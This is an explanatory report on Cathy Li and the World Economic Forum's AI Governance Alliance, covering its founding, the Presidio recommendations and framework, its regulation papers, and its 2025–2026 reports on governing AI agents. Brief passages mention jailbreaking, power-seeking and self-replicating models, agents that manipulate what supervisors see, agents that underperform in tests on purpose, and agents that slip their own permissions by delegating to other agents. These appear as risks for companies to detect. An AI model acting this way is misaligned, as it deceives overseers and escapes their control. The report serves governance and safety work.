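# Cathy Li and the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance

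## Cathy Li's career and the founding of the Alliance, 2018 to June 2023

Cathy Li leads the World Economic Forum's work on artificial intelligence. The Forum is a non-profit foundation in Geneva that brings business and political leaders together and is best known for its annual meeting in Davos. Li also oversees the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments, universities and civil society organisations that the Forum launched in June 2023 and later renamed the AI Global Alliance. The Alliance publishes reports on how organisations should build, use and regulate AI. Neither the Alliance nor the Forum can enforce the recommendations, so their influence depends on who takes part and who chooses to follow them.

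### The Forum and its powers

The Forum dates from 1971. It employs more than 1,000 people in six offices and divides its work among 11 centres, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our institutional framework*. Its member companies, mostly large multinationals, provide most of its money. In 2015 the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organisation for public-private cooperation, according to an earlier edition of *Our Institutional Framework*. It is still a private foundation, not a UN agency. It can convene people, publish reports and collect voluntary commitments, but it cannot make binding rules.

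*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for a single global AI regulator, discusses the Forum's technology unit, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which opened in 2017. It argues that the centre could not become the regulator because it is part of a non-governmental organisation, but that the centre is influential enough that anyone designing such a body would have to take it into account.

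The Forum works by multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups make rules and norms together, rather than governments making them alone. It argues that problems now move too fast and are too interconnected for any one country or sector to solve. Gleckman (2023) disagrees in *Multistakeholderism*. He is a former UN trade official who wrote for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, and the Transnational Institute, a network of activist scholars. He points out that participants are volunteers, who can join when it seems worthwhile and leave when it no longer does. The founders also choose the other participants, and in his view they choose people friendly to business, whose presence improves the companies' public image.

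Gleckman was writing about such bodies across the UN system and set out to argue against them, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to the Alliance. But two of his points, about who participates and what they have bound themselves to do, are easy to examine in the Alliance's case.

### From advertising to AI policy

Li came to the Forum from advertising. She had been a partner at GroupM, the media investment arm of the advertising group WPP, and had worked in London, New York and Beijing. An older Forum biography lists her earlier fields as digital media buying, data and analytics, content, strategic consulting and financial communications. She holds an MBA from Columbia Business School.

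Li joined the Forum in 2018 and worked on media, then on online safety and the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting heavily in the early 2020s. According to her biography, she led a coalition on digital safety and a project called Defining and Building the Metaverse. By the spring of 2023 her title was Head of AI, Data and Metaverse, which many sources still use. She was also second in command at the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and sat on the Forum's executive committee.

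Li now works at the Centre for AI Excellence, the unit that now runs the Alliance. The World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li* page gives her title as "Senior Director" in the heading and "Head" in the text below. An earlier version of the page had "Head" in both places and still used the Alliance's old name. One may be a staff grade and the other a job, but the Forum does not explain the difference.

### The Global AI Action Alliance

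The Forum had set up similar groups before Li took charge of AI. In 2019 it created a Global AI Council to steer its work in the field, whose members included Brad Smith of Microsoft and Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, as VentureBeat reported. On 28 January 2021 it launched the Global AI Action Alliance, with more than 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics.

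The reasoning behind it appears in the World Economic Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021), a fact sheet for journalists. Over 175 organisations had already proposed ethical principles for AI, and the remaining task was to put them into practice. Members would identify promising tools for ethical AI, try them out and spread the ones that worked. The stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of "inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI", so the Forum was already interested in adoption in 2021, before the subject became prominent in its AI work.

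Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds AI and data projects, co-chaired the steering committee. IBM offered members its own procedure for vetting uses of data and technology, and consultants to help them apply it. According to VentureBeat, the foundation paid for the alliance with $500,000 from a $40 million programme. The $500,000 was a small sum for a body meant to change practice worldwide.

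Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, reports that Dhar's measure of success was whether the members developed projects together within the first year. Dhar also thought AI was in "too few hands" and wanted civil society to help choose which problems to work on before anyone built the products.

It is hard to tell whether the alliance met his test or how it ended. The Forum does not seem to have announced a closure. When it launched the new Alliance in 2023, it wrote that the initiative "expands on the existing framework", without naming the framework. The timeline in the Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* starts in June 2023 and has no entry for the earlier alliance. The Forum most likely let the earlier alliance lapse or absorbed it into the new one, but this is an inference from the apparent lack of any statement about what happened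 to it.

In 2021 the Forum's head of AI was Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister and former judge who had been working on AI ethics since at least 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* page. By June 2023 she was running another organisation, the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, and the AI portfolio was held by Li, an executive with a background in media, data and communications.

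### The San Francisco summit

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew wide attention to generative AI, meaning models that produce new material such as text, images, audio, video or software code. On 26-28 April 2023 the Forum held Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI at its centre in the Presidio, a former army post in San Francisco. AI Commons co-hosted it. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, urged action "before the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes", in a statement published in Modern Diplomacy's *Business, Academia and Government Collaborate on Generative AI Development*.

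More than 100 people took part. The steering committee had eight members: three from Meta, two from Google, one from Sony and two from universities. They included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The wider list of contributors includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Singapore's minister of communications, officials from the United States, Denmark, Brazil and Rwanda, and a few people from civil society groups. Nobody on the list is from OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, or its rival Anthropic.

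The summit produced 30 recommendations, which the Forum published as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). The first 16 deal with developing and releasing AI systems, 17 to 21 with open innovation and international collaboration, and 22 to 30 with social progress (education, work and access to the technology).

Recommendation 6 is about red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Forum wants teams of mixed gender, background and experience to do this from a model's design through to its release. The mix matters because testers mostly find the failures they can imagine. For example, a team of English-speaking security engineers could easily miss that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili.

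Under recommendations 10 and 11, companies should document how generated content was made, so that users can tell it from human work, and providers should make it clear when a person is talking to a machine. The only mechanism named is watermarking, which embeds a signal in a system's output.

Proposal 13, the most demanding, calls for a step-by-step review of AI models and products before and after they go on sale, comparable to clinical trials or the checks on new cars. An independent auditor or an international agency would oversee the reviews to keep them uniform, and certificates or licences "could be used" to limit harm. Read literally, this is a large step. A company generally cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the trial results, and a licence for AI models would give whoever issues it the same power to refuse. But the recommendation does not specify which models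 would need a review, what would count as failing one, who would pay the auditor or what law would set up the agency. It also offers the auditor and the agency as alternatives, although an auditor hired by the developer is in a very different position from a public body that can keep a product off the market.

Recommendation 18 is for producers and researchers to put source code, models, datasets and tests into a common open registry so that academics can work with them. Recommendation 7 is for producers to make models available "without compromising safety". The two may be incompatible for a model that could help someone do serious damage, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it. The document does not say which recommendation should take priority.

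Recommendation 21, on global governance, is softly worded. Policy-makers "should consider devoting efforts towards creating" a global AI governance initiative that would gather experts from many fields, promote a shared understanding of responsible AI, widen access to infrastructure and help countries align their responses. The text contains no mention of a treaty, inspectors or penalties. A body of that kind could not run the reviews in recommendation 13, and the document does not connect the two.

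Recommendation 29 is for public and private bodies to supply developing countries with resources, training and expertise through partnerships across borders and sectors. Recommendation 27 is for public investment in research infrastructure, so that researchers in poorly served regions can get computing power. The Forum describes the problem behind both in its introduction to the second group of recommendations, where it states that the most advanced research tends to take place in private companies in a few countries. Neither recommendation specifies an amount or how governments and companies should divide the cost.

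The whole document is vague in this way, and none of its 30 recommendations sets a deadline or a measurable target. This is probably largely because of how the text was written. The Forum describes a bottom-up process in which participants reached consensus, and competitors, academics and officials can agree on a review more easily than on who may fail it.

The contributors page lists authors separately from co-chairs, steering committee and other contributors, and the four authors appear to be Li and three Forum colleagues, Benjamin Larsen, Hubert Halopé and Lucia Velasco. Li therefore seems to have helped write the recommendations, but the Forum presents them as what the participants agreed on, so they are weak evidence of her own opinions.

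### The launch

The World Economic Forum published the recommendations on 14 June 2023. The next day the World Economic Forum (2023) announced the AI Governance Alliance, which would build on them and turn them into practical guidance. It gave the Alliance three areas of work:

- **Safe systems and technologies.** This group looks for agreement on the safeguards that developers should build in. Its main subject is foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many different tasks.
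- **Sustainable applications and transformation.** This one studies how businesses can adopt generative AI responsibly and what they gain from it. By January 2024 the Forum had changed "sustainable" in the name to "responsible".
- **Resilient governance and regulation.** Here the work is to compare countries' approaches to AI, make their rules more compatible and widen access to the technology.

These descriptions are based on the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024), the three groups' first publication. IBM Consulting helped lead the first two groups, and Accenture helped lead the third. Both firms advise companies on using AI, so they had a commercial interest, especially in the second group's subject.

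In the announcement, the Forum quoted Jeremy Jurgens, one of its managing directors, along with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Gary Cohn of IBM. The four company representatives all welcomed the Alliance, and their companies all develop AI and sell it or release it for free. Clegg added that powerful technologies should not develop only "behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley", a position that suited Meta, which was then releasing models for others to download. The Forum promised to combine the knowledge of companies, governments and civil society, but it quoted no minister, academic or campaigner. It did not quote Li either, though she and Jurgens published an article on AI governance that month.

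Gleckman is right about obligations. The announcement contains no promise by any member to carry out the Presidio Recommendations, and a company could join the Alliance without changing anything it did. The record only partly supports his point about membership. The steering committee that the World Economic Forum listed in January 2024 had 17 members. Eleven came from companies, including OpenAI, which had been missing from the summit's list. Three were government ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and three were academics. Membership clearly tilted towards business, but this does not show that the Forum chose the other six because they were compliant. The committee had no one from a union, a charity or a campaign group, whereas the 2021 alliance's steering committee had included Sharan Burrow, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation, and had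 Dhar, the president of a charitable foundation, as its co-chair.

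## The Alliance's advice on safe models and on regulation, 2024

In January 2024 the Alliance published its first three papers, one from each of its three working groups. At the time it had over 250 members from more than 200 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance* page. A longer white paper on regulation followed in October. The Forum lists Li as a contributor to two of the January papers, on safety and on regulation, and she co-signed the foreword of the October paper. These three papers carry a notice that their contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the people involved, so they show what the Alliance recommended but only hint at what Li thinks.

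### The Presidio AI Framework

The Alliance's working group on safe systems wrote the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) with IBM Consulting. One company often trains a foundation model and another builds a product on it. The group wrote the framework because there was little agreement on which guardrails (measures to reduce a system's risks) belong at which stage, or who should be responsible for them.

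The framework has four main roles. Model creators design, train and release a model. Model adapters adjust it for a particular task. Model users use it directly through the creator's interface, such as a chat page, while application users reach it through a product that runs on an adapted model. Creators and adapters may have validators, who test the model from inside the organisation, and auditors, who certify it from outside.

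Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, divides responsibility in a similar way. But its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* also gives a role to hosting services, the sites that make open models available. The Presidio list leaves them out, which is a gap because a host can stop offering a dangerous model even when its creator has lost control of it.

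A model's life cycle begins with data management, when the creator chooses among sources such as public data, copyrighted works, private records and pages collected from the web. The creator then builds the model, tests and approves it, and decides how to release it. An adapter picks a released model, weighs the risks of the intended use and adjusts the model, using methods that range from carefully written prompts to further training. In the last phase, integration, the adapted model becomes part of an application. Model users skip adaptation and integration, so they depend entirely on the guardrails the creator put in.

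Creators can choose among five types of release, ranging from fully closed to fully open. The idea of this gradient comes from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The middle option is an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model.

| Release type | What outsiders can do | Safety gain | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Very little | The creator controls all use, and responsibility is clear | Outsiders can hardly audit the model |
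| Hosted | Use the model through the creator's interface | The creator can block sensitive requests and track use | Outsiders still have little insight into the model |
| API | Connect their own software and adapt the model | More people can find flaws while the creator keeps control | Attackers may work out details of the model |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the released components themselves | More transparency and flexibility | Users may bypass guardrails, and the creator struggles to monitor use |
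| Fully open | Inspect and change every component | The most auditing, and outside help with safety | A higher chance of misuse, and unclear accountability |

A company choosing between an API and a download can use the group's table to see which risks to worry about, but the group does not estimate how much risk each step adds. The step from an API to a download probably adds the most, because a creator can switch off an API but cannot recall a model that has been downloaded.

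### Guardrails and their limits

The framework highlights two guardrails for each of three phases. The first guardrail for the building phase is red teaming, which should cover problems such as jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), leaks of personal information and false output. The group concedes that red teaming works better on known weaknesses than on unknown ones, especially before a model is widely used.

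The other building guardrail is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the creator trains a second model to predict those ratings, then uses the predictions to train the first model further. This can make answers more useful and less harmful, but it can also introduce the raters' biases. The group also notes privacy and security concerns about the data. Creators can speed up both guardrails by having language models write the attacks or give the feedback, but the group warns that this automation may bring new vulnerabilities that are not fully identified.

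The group advises creators to publish documentation of a model and its data at release, and to restrict the model's use through licences, filters and tracking. It is hard to decide which facts those who adapt a model need and how much a company may keep secret, and the group found a lack of standard licences and good filtering tools. It recommends tracking users but acknowledges that creators have difficulty doing this once a model is downloadable. Its advice on restrictions therefore works best for models that can't be downloaded, although these need the restrictions least.

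During adaptation, companies should check for drift, where a model's output moves away from what they expect as data and conditions change. They may also watermark the output, although people can remove the watermark or get around it by paraphrasing the text.

These measures are reasonable, and the group is open about their weaknesses, but it tested none of them. The paper contains no experiment comparing guardrails and no example of a company that had fewer failures because it followed the framework.

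### Shifting left

The group's main recommendation is to "shift left", a term from software engineering. If a project plan runs from left to right, shifting a test left means doing it earlier, when a fault is usually cheaper to fix. The framework has three such moves:

1. From release to building: the creator puts guardrails in while making the model, and records facts about the model and its data along the way.
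2. From adaptation or use to release: the creator adds further guardrails, sets rules for use and writes documentation for the people who will work with the model later.
3. From application to adaptation: the adapter reads that documentation, adds guardrails for the particular use and documents them for application users.

The paper briefly mentions requests to delete personal data as a reason to do this. In an invented example, a bank downloads a model, trains it further on old letters to customers and uses it to draft replies. A customer then asks the bank to delete her data. The bank can easily remove her letters from its files, but the model may have memorised her address and could put it in a letter to someone else. To remove it, the bank could discard its adapted model and repeat the training without her letters. It could also filter her name out of the model's replies, but that would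 only hide the data.

Suppose instead the model had learned her address from a web page in the creator's original training data. Repeating the bank's part of the training would not remove it. The creator would have to retrain the original model, at far greater cost, and the bank would have to download the new version and adapt it again.

Under the first move, the creator would have stripped addresses from the training data. Under the second, the creator would have documented what personal data might remain, and the bank could have chosen another model. Under the third, the bank would have removed names before training, or kept the letters in a separate database for the model to search. Deleting her letters from that database would remove the bank's copy without retraining the model.

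The example also shows a weakness in the framework. The creator would pay to clean the data, while much of the benefit would go to the bank and its customer. The group argues that organisations that shift left can reduce their legal and reputational risk, which is true for some creators. But a company that gives a model away and has no contract with the bank may not care much about that risk, and nothing in the framework would oblige it to clean the data.

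Other researchers have also proposed shifting left. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced models and suggests more specific research, such as ways to remove material on making pathogens from training data.

### Comparing countries' rules

The Presidio paper leaves government regulation to its companion, the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), which the Alliance's governance group wrote with Accenture. The group sorts national policies into four approaches:

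- A risk-based approach ties obligations to the harm a system could do. The example is the EU's AI Act, under which software that screens job applicants has more duties than a spam filter. Such rules are proportionate, but assessing the risks can be complicated.
- A rules-based approach sets detailed requirements, as in China's 2023 measures on generative AI. Authorities can enforce them consistently, though rigid rules can raise costs.
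- A principles-based approach leaves organisations to work out the details. Canada's 2023 voluntary code is the example. It adapts easily to new technology, but companies may interpret the same principle differently.
- An outcomes-based approach sets results and lets companies decide how to reach them, as in Japan's 2022 guidelines. This can be cheap to comply with, but the outcomes may be vague and accountability may be spread thinly.

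The group acknowledges that countries mix these approaches. Its scheme also somewhat obscures whether rules are binding, which a company deciding what it must do would want to know first. The EU and Chinese texts are binding law, while Canada's code and Japan's guidelines are voluntary.

The paper then sets out two debates. One is about whether policy should focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) or on harms that AI already causes. Those who put existential risk first argue that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, and that tackling the largest questions early could even prevent overregulation. Their critics call the danger speculative and say it draws money and attention away from harms that scientists can study now. Those who put present harms first point to the damage to marginalised people and argue that dealing with known problems will also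 help with later ones. Their critics object that ordinary policy goals may miss the long-term risks.

The main question is how much the work on one problem helps with the other. Independent audits and incident reports would be useful for both, but a test for bias in lending decisions would reveal little about whether a system might resist being shut down. The group does not discuss such cases or take a side.

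The other debate is about open and closed models. Supporters of open models say they spread access, increase competition and let outsiders study risks. Opponents answer that malicious users also get access, and that developers struggle to fix flaws in copies they do not control. Closed models are easier to repair and protect commercial secrets, but they concentrate power and make everyone else dependent on a few providers. The five release types in the Presidio paper are more useful than a choice between open and closed, because a regulator could allow access to a model through an API but object to its release for download.

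The group wants countries to cooperate on making their AI rules interoperable, so that work done to comply with one country's rules counts towards complying with another's. Without interoperability, companies could face separate regimes and prohibitive costs. The group's main tool is common technical standards, developed through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It reports the criticism that standards shift regulatory power from governments to private actors, and admits that countries may ignore standards they had no part in writing.

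This is one reason the group wants to include the Global South, which the paper defines as underrepresented countries in regions including sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The paper cites a 2023 study that found 114 of 193 countries had no national AI strategy. It also reports that China, the EU and North America account for 46% of AI policy and governance frameworks, compared with 5.7% for Latin America and 2.4% for Africa. Poorer countries often lack computing power, training data in their own languages, specialists and well-funded regulators. The group asks for "co-governance" with these countries but does not say how many seats or votes they should have, or who should pay for the computing power.

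### The October 2024 white paper

Li signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) with Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer. They describe the paper as a "clear roadmap" for policy-makers, and they too call for interoperability. The same governance group, which by then had over 110 members, contributed to the paper.

The paper first advises governments to look at existing law before writing new law. Rules on privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition already apply to generative AI, although some conflict. For example, data protection law requires a bank to collect as little personal information as it can, while rules against money laundering require thorough checks on its clients. The bank in the earlier illustration might have to keep some of the records that its customer wants deleted. The paper also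 urges governments to clarify whether developers may train on copyrighted works, and sets out the arguments of creators and developers without choosing between them.

In the white paper, the Alliance moved away from the Presidio Recommendations of 2023, which had suggested reviews like those for clinical trials and possibly licences. The paper starts from existing regulators and mentions "standards for market entry" only in a table.

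The paper covers responsibility along the supply chain more fully than the Presidio paper does. A few foundation models serve many applications, so a fault in one model can spread widely. The developer sees little of what users do, the company using the model sees little of the training data, and both may be unable to explain a particular output. The paper recommends general guidance on who is responsible, with room to decide difficult cases individually. It advises governments to consider each party's control, influence and resources, and whether that party can put the harm right. It also advises them to encourage documentation and require some means of tracing outputs to their origin.

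In the bank's case, this would probably make the creator responsible for the web data and the bank responsible for its letters. That is sensible, but the paper gives no rule for dividing the compensation if both contributed to the same leak, and a large developer and a small adapter could argue about "control" for a long time.

People disagree about who should enforce the rules. Some want a central AI agency to deal with highly capable foundation models. Others think existing regulators know more about particular uses of AI and are less prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. According to the paper, many would prefer a council to advise and coordinate those regulators. Spain set up a central authority to enforce the AI Act, while France may rely on existing bodies such as its data protection authority.

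The white paper recommends checking first whether existing regulators can oversee AI. This makes sense for a bank's chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic tool. It is less convincing for the underlying model, because a banking regulator and a health regulator could each examine a product in their own sector without examining the model both products share. The point about capture is not decisive either, since companies can also capture a sector regulator.

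The second part of the paper covers industry, universities and civil society. Governments could reward responsible companies with tax incentives, grants or preference in public contracts, and could consider tax rates that favour AI designed to assist workers rather than replace them. Researchers need data and computing power, and civil society groups need money for independent assessments and a place on new task forces from the start.

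The last part, on preparing for the future, includes a short passage on emergent capabilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. The examples include "power-seeking behaviours", in which a system tries to gain resources and authority, and autonomous replication, in which it copies itself without human help. The paper says governments should monitor such developments and work with industry on which risks companies must disclose. It calls for suitable benchmarks but does not propose any, and it does not state what a government should do if a model fails one. It also does not tell companies whether to stop training or whom to contact if they find a model copying itself to outside servers.

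Elsewhere the authors go further than the Presidio Recommendations. They call for treaties or similar agreements to prohibit certain kinds of generative AI research and use, but do not name the kinds. They also warn against putting long-term risks ahead of harms that people have already identified, and so lean towards one side of the debate that the January paper left open.

### Uptake, and regulation in late 2026

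There does not seem to be a public example of a government basing a rule on these papers, or of a company reporting that it had put the Presidio AI Framework into practice, though companies may have used the advice privately. The white paper recommends that governments assess the framework, but the Alliance produced both. Outsiders have mostly summarized the papers. Baig and Khan's *The Presidio AI Framework* (2024) explains the framework on the website of Securiti, the software company where they work, and the cybersecurity firm Schellman published an overview, *WEF AI Governance Alliance Briefing Papers* (2024). CEDA's *AI Leadership Summit 2025 Highlights* presented the October paper to an Australian audience.

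The Presidio paper promised a fuller list of guardrails and a checklist for putting the framework into practice, but the checklist does not seem to have appeared. It would have been the most useful part for a company, because the published framework has no pass mark and does not specify what evidence to keep. Other bodies have since produced guidance at that level of detail, including the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which covers individual controls in 18 areas.

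Competition from other guidance may explain some of the low uptake. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) condenses over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports and notes that many organisations lack the resources to work through so much advice. Laws can still draw on voluntary guidance. Several US agencies refer to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and Colorado's original AI Act let companies use it as a basis for a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Colorado replaced that law in 2026. NIST had the advantage of being a government body, which the Alliance is not.

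In September 2025 the World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* reported that 81% of companies were at an early stage of responsible AI. The figure does not measure the effect of the Alliance's papers, but suggests that most companies had not yet done what the papers recommend.

According to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), the Trump administration rolled back most of its predecessor's AI safety rules during 2025, US states became the main regulators, and pressure grew in Europe to simplify the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

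In the United States, companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Congress has passed none of the three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

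## The Alliance's move towards AI adoption, 2024 to 2026

The second of the Alliance's three January 2024 papers, the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024), is for organisations that want to use AI. The Alliance's working group on applications produced it with IBM Consulting, drawing on interviews and workshops. The Forum lists Li as a contributor to this paper too.

A company starts with a list of use cases, meaning particular jobs it might give to AI, and puts each through three "evaluation gates" in whatever order suits it:

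- Business impact: does the use case fit the company's goals? It might speed up existing work, let more people do what used to take an expert, or solve a problem that people could not.
- Operational readiness: does the company have clean data, the right staff and enough computing power? Can it trace which model and which data led to an answer?
- Investment strategy: should it take an open model, buy one or build its own? How soon will the project pay off, and can other departments reuse it?

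The company goes ahead with the best ideas and reworks the rest. But the group sets no minimum for any gate. A bank that wants AI to draft letters could find large savings at the first gate and poor records of its data at the second, and it could not learn from the paper how good the records have to be. The gates are useful for structuring a discussion, but two companies could easily reach opposite decisions on the same project.

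For projects that go ahead, the group wants legal, IT, security, personnel and sustainability staff to share responsibility. It calls an AI ethics council "indispensable for any organization", though a small firm may use an outside one. Communications staff should explain the technology's failings as well as its strengths. Personnel managers should be involved from the start so they can assess the effect on jobs and plan training, and employees should help come up with use cases. The group acknowledges that clerical jobs, traditionally held by women, are the most exposed and may disappear in some developing countries. It recommends retraining but gives no advice on what companies owe workers they no longer need.

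The paper illustrates the benefits with six cases. All are successes, and one is a project of IBM's own with NASA.

### The change of subject and of name

The World Economic Forum released the January 2024 papers under the headline *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two years later, its main AI announcement before Davos was *From Potential to Performance* (2026), about companies that earn a return on their use of AI.

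The World Economic Forum's timeline for the Alliance shows the same change. The October 2024 white paper is the last report listed that is mainly about how governments should regulate AI. A primer on AI agents followed in December 2024, a series on particular industries in January 2025 and a report on energy in December 2025. Of the seven reports published in the first half of 2026, two are about national AI infrastructure and investment, and five are about how organisations can adopt AI or rebuild themselves around it. The Alliance produced all seven with firms that sell advice on AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*, three were with Accenture, two with Bain and one each with Capgemini and Kearney.

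The AI Governance Alliance became the "AI Global Alliance" between November 2025 and January 2026. Li still used the old name when she co-signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), while the Forum's *Proof over Promise* (2026) uses the new one. The Forum does not seem to have published a reason, and its timeline uses the new name even for the June 2023 launch. "Global" suits a programme that deals less with regulation, and "governance" may also have become less welcome in Washington, but both explanations are guesses.

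The Centre for AI Excellence has no published founding date either. On 22 January 2025, The Innovator's *New Report Weighs The Benefits And Risks Of AI Agents* (2025) still gave Li her old title. By September the World Economic Forum was quoting her as head of the new centre, so the Forum probably set it up between those dates. Its *Centre for AI Excellence* page lists three pillars, in this order: adoption, preparing countries for AI, and trustworthy technology and governance.

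The Alliance now has 603 members from more than 500 organisations, according to the page with the timeline, up from about 250 members in January 2024. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page gives higher figures of over 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations, and the Forum does not explain the difference.

The three original working groups have become seven workstreams, described on the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* page. Three focus on companies: AI Transformation of Industries, AI-First Enterprises and MINDS, a programme that showcases successful AI projects. AI and Energy Impact covers energy use, and AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration covers national and regional strategy. Frontier AI Systems and Technologies and Resilient AI Governance and Regulation continue the work of the original groups on safety and regulation. The Alliance still covers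 governance, but most of its recent governance advice is about what companies should do internally.

One example is the September 2025 playbook, written with Accenture, which offers nine "plays" in three areas for organisations that want to apply the ethical principles they have on paper. It also covers how governments can help. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* page states that less than 1% of organisations have fully put responsible AI into operation "in a comprehensive and anticipatory manner". That is a very high standard, so the figure does not mean that the rest have no safeguards.

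The Forum argues there that responsible AI helps innovation grow and is "far from a constraint". This is true when a safeguard prevents a failure that would have cost the company money. The argument is less convincing when the harm would fall on people outside the company. A licence, which the Presidio Recommendations had suggested, would bind the company in both cases.

### Classifying and authorising AI agents

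The Alliance's most detailed recent work on safety is about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as databases, email and payment systems with limited supervision. The Alliance published a three-part series on agents with Capgemini, starting with the December 2024 primer. Its safe systems group worked on the two later reports, from November 2025 and May 2026, which draw on meetings, workshops and interviews. The November 2025 report cites a survey of executives in which 82% of organisations planned to adopt agents within one to three years.

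The same report describes an agent along seven dimensions and uses a robot vacuum cleaner as a simple example:

| Dimension | What it describes | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the agent does | Finds its way around a home and cleans floors |
| Role | Whether it is a specialist or a generalist | Specialist |
| Predictability | Whether the same input leads to the same output | Deterministic |
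| Autonomy | How far it decides when and how to act | Medium |
| Authority | What it has permission to do | Low |
| Use case | The field it works in | Household cleaning |
| Environment | How complex and changeable its surroundings are | Moderate |

The distinction between autonomy and authority is the most useful part. An agent that decides how to search a company's invoices for duplicates but can only read them has high autonomy and low authority. If another agent follows a fixed rule to pay every invoice under $500, it has low autonomy but much more authority. The second agent is a simpler program, but it could lose the company money overnight.

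After classifying an agent, the company evaluates it by measuring how often it completes its tasks, how long it takes, what errors it makes and how it handles unusual cases. Testing starts in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment, and moves to a closely watched trial before full use. The group warns that public benchmarks rarely capture the unclear goals and changing workflows of a real office. The company then estimates how likely and how harmful each failure would be, and chooses safeguards to match.

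Every agent should have access only to what its task requires. The company should log the agent's actions, and staff should be able to do the work by hand if it fails. Human oversight varies with the risk. A person approves each final decision of a risky or unpredictable agent ("human in the loop"), but only has to watch an agent in a stable setting and be able to step in ("human on the loop").

The World Economic Forum's *Proof over Promise* describes companies that already do something like this. Siemens and Schneider Electric let AI adjust building temperatures by itself, because mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. People must check the output of Ant Group's diagnostic system before anyone acts on it.

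The November 2025 report has no cut-off between low and high on any dimension, and a company eager to deploy an agent could rate it generously. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), published in May, partly deals with this by requiring a written decision with named people behind it. Li co-signed that foreword too. The report introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, or ACAP, a record of what one agent may do in one workflow. It has seven sections:

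1. The agent's identity, purpose and limits.
2. The workflow, users, systems, data and countries involved.
3. Which actions the agent may take, which need approval and which the company forbids.
4. The technical controls that enforce those limits.
5. The test results the agent needs before release, and before it gets more freedom.
6. Monitoring, incidents and changes.
7. Who signed off, and when they must review the decision.

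The company fills in the profile over three phases: design, deployment and monitoring. The agent cannot move to the next phase until the relevant sections are complete and the responsible people have approved them. If the company later wants to give the agent a new tool or wider powers, it needs new evidence and new signatures.

The group also sorts deployments into three levels. At the first, an agent works inside one organisation. At the second, agents from several organisations interact on one platform with common rules. At the third, they interact across platforms with no central authority, and each company needs stronger proof of an agent's identity and permissions. The group admits it has no general solution for conflicts between the permissions of a buyer's agent and those of a seller's agent.

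It does have a clear rule for agents that call on other agents. The second agent may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose a coordinating agent may read invoices and draft payments, and it calls a payment agent that may draft and send payments. On this job, the payment agent may only draft payments, because the coordinating agent doesn't have permission to send them. Without the rule, the coordinating agent could get around its own limits by asking another agent to act for it.

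The May 2026 report is also more realistic about human oversight. Reviewers get tired, agents can act faster than people can check, and people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. The group suggests rotating reviewers, testing them with cases whose answers are known, and saving their attention for actions with serious consequences, while fixed rules in software handle the rest.

The ACAP report is more specific about power-seeking AI than the October 2024 white paper. It advises companies to contain an agent immediately and investigate if it collects unusual amounts of data or passwords, tries to influence what its supervisors see, or deliberately does badly in tests. This is good advice, though an agent that can hide its abilities in a test may also be hard to catch in the logs.

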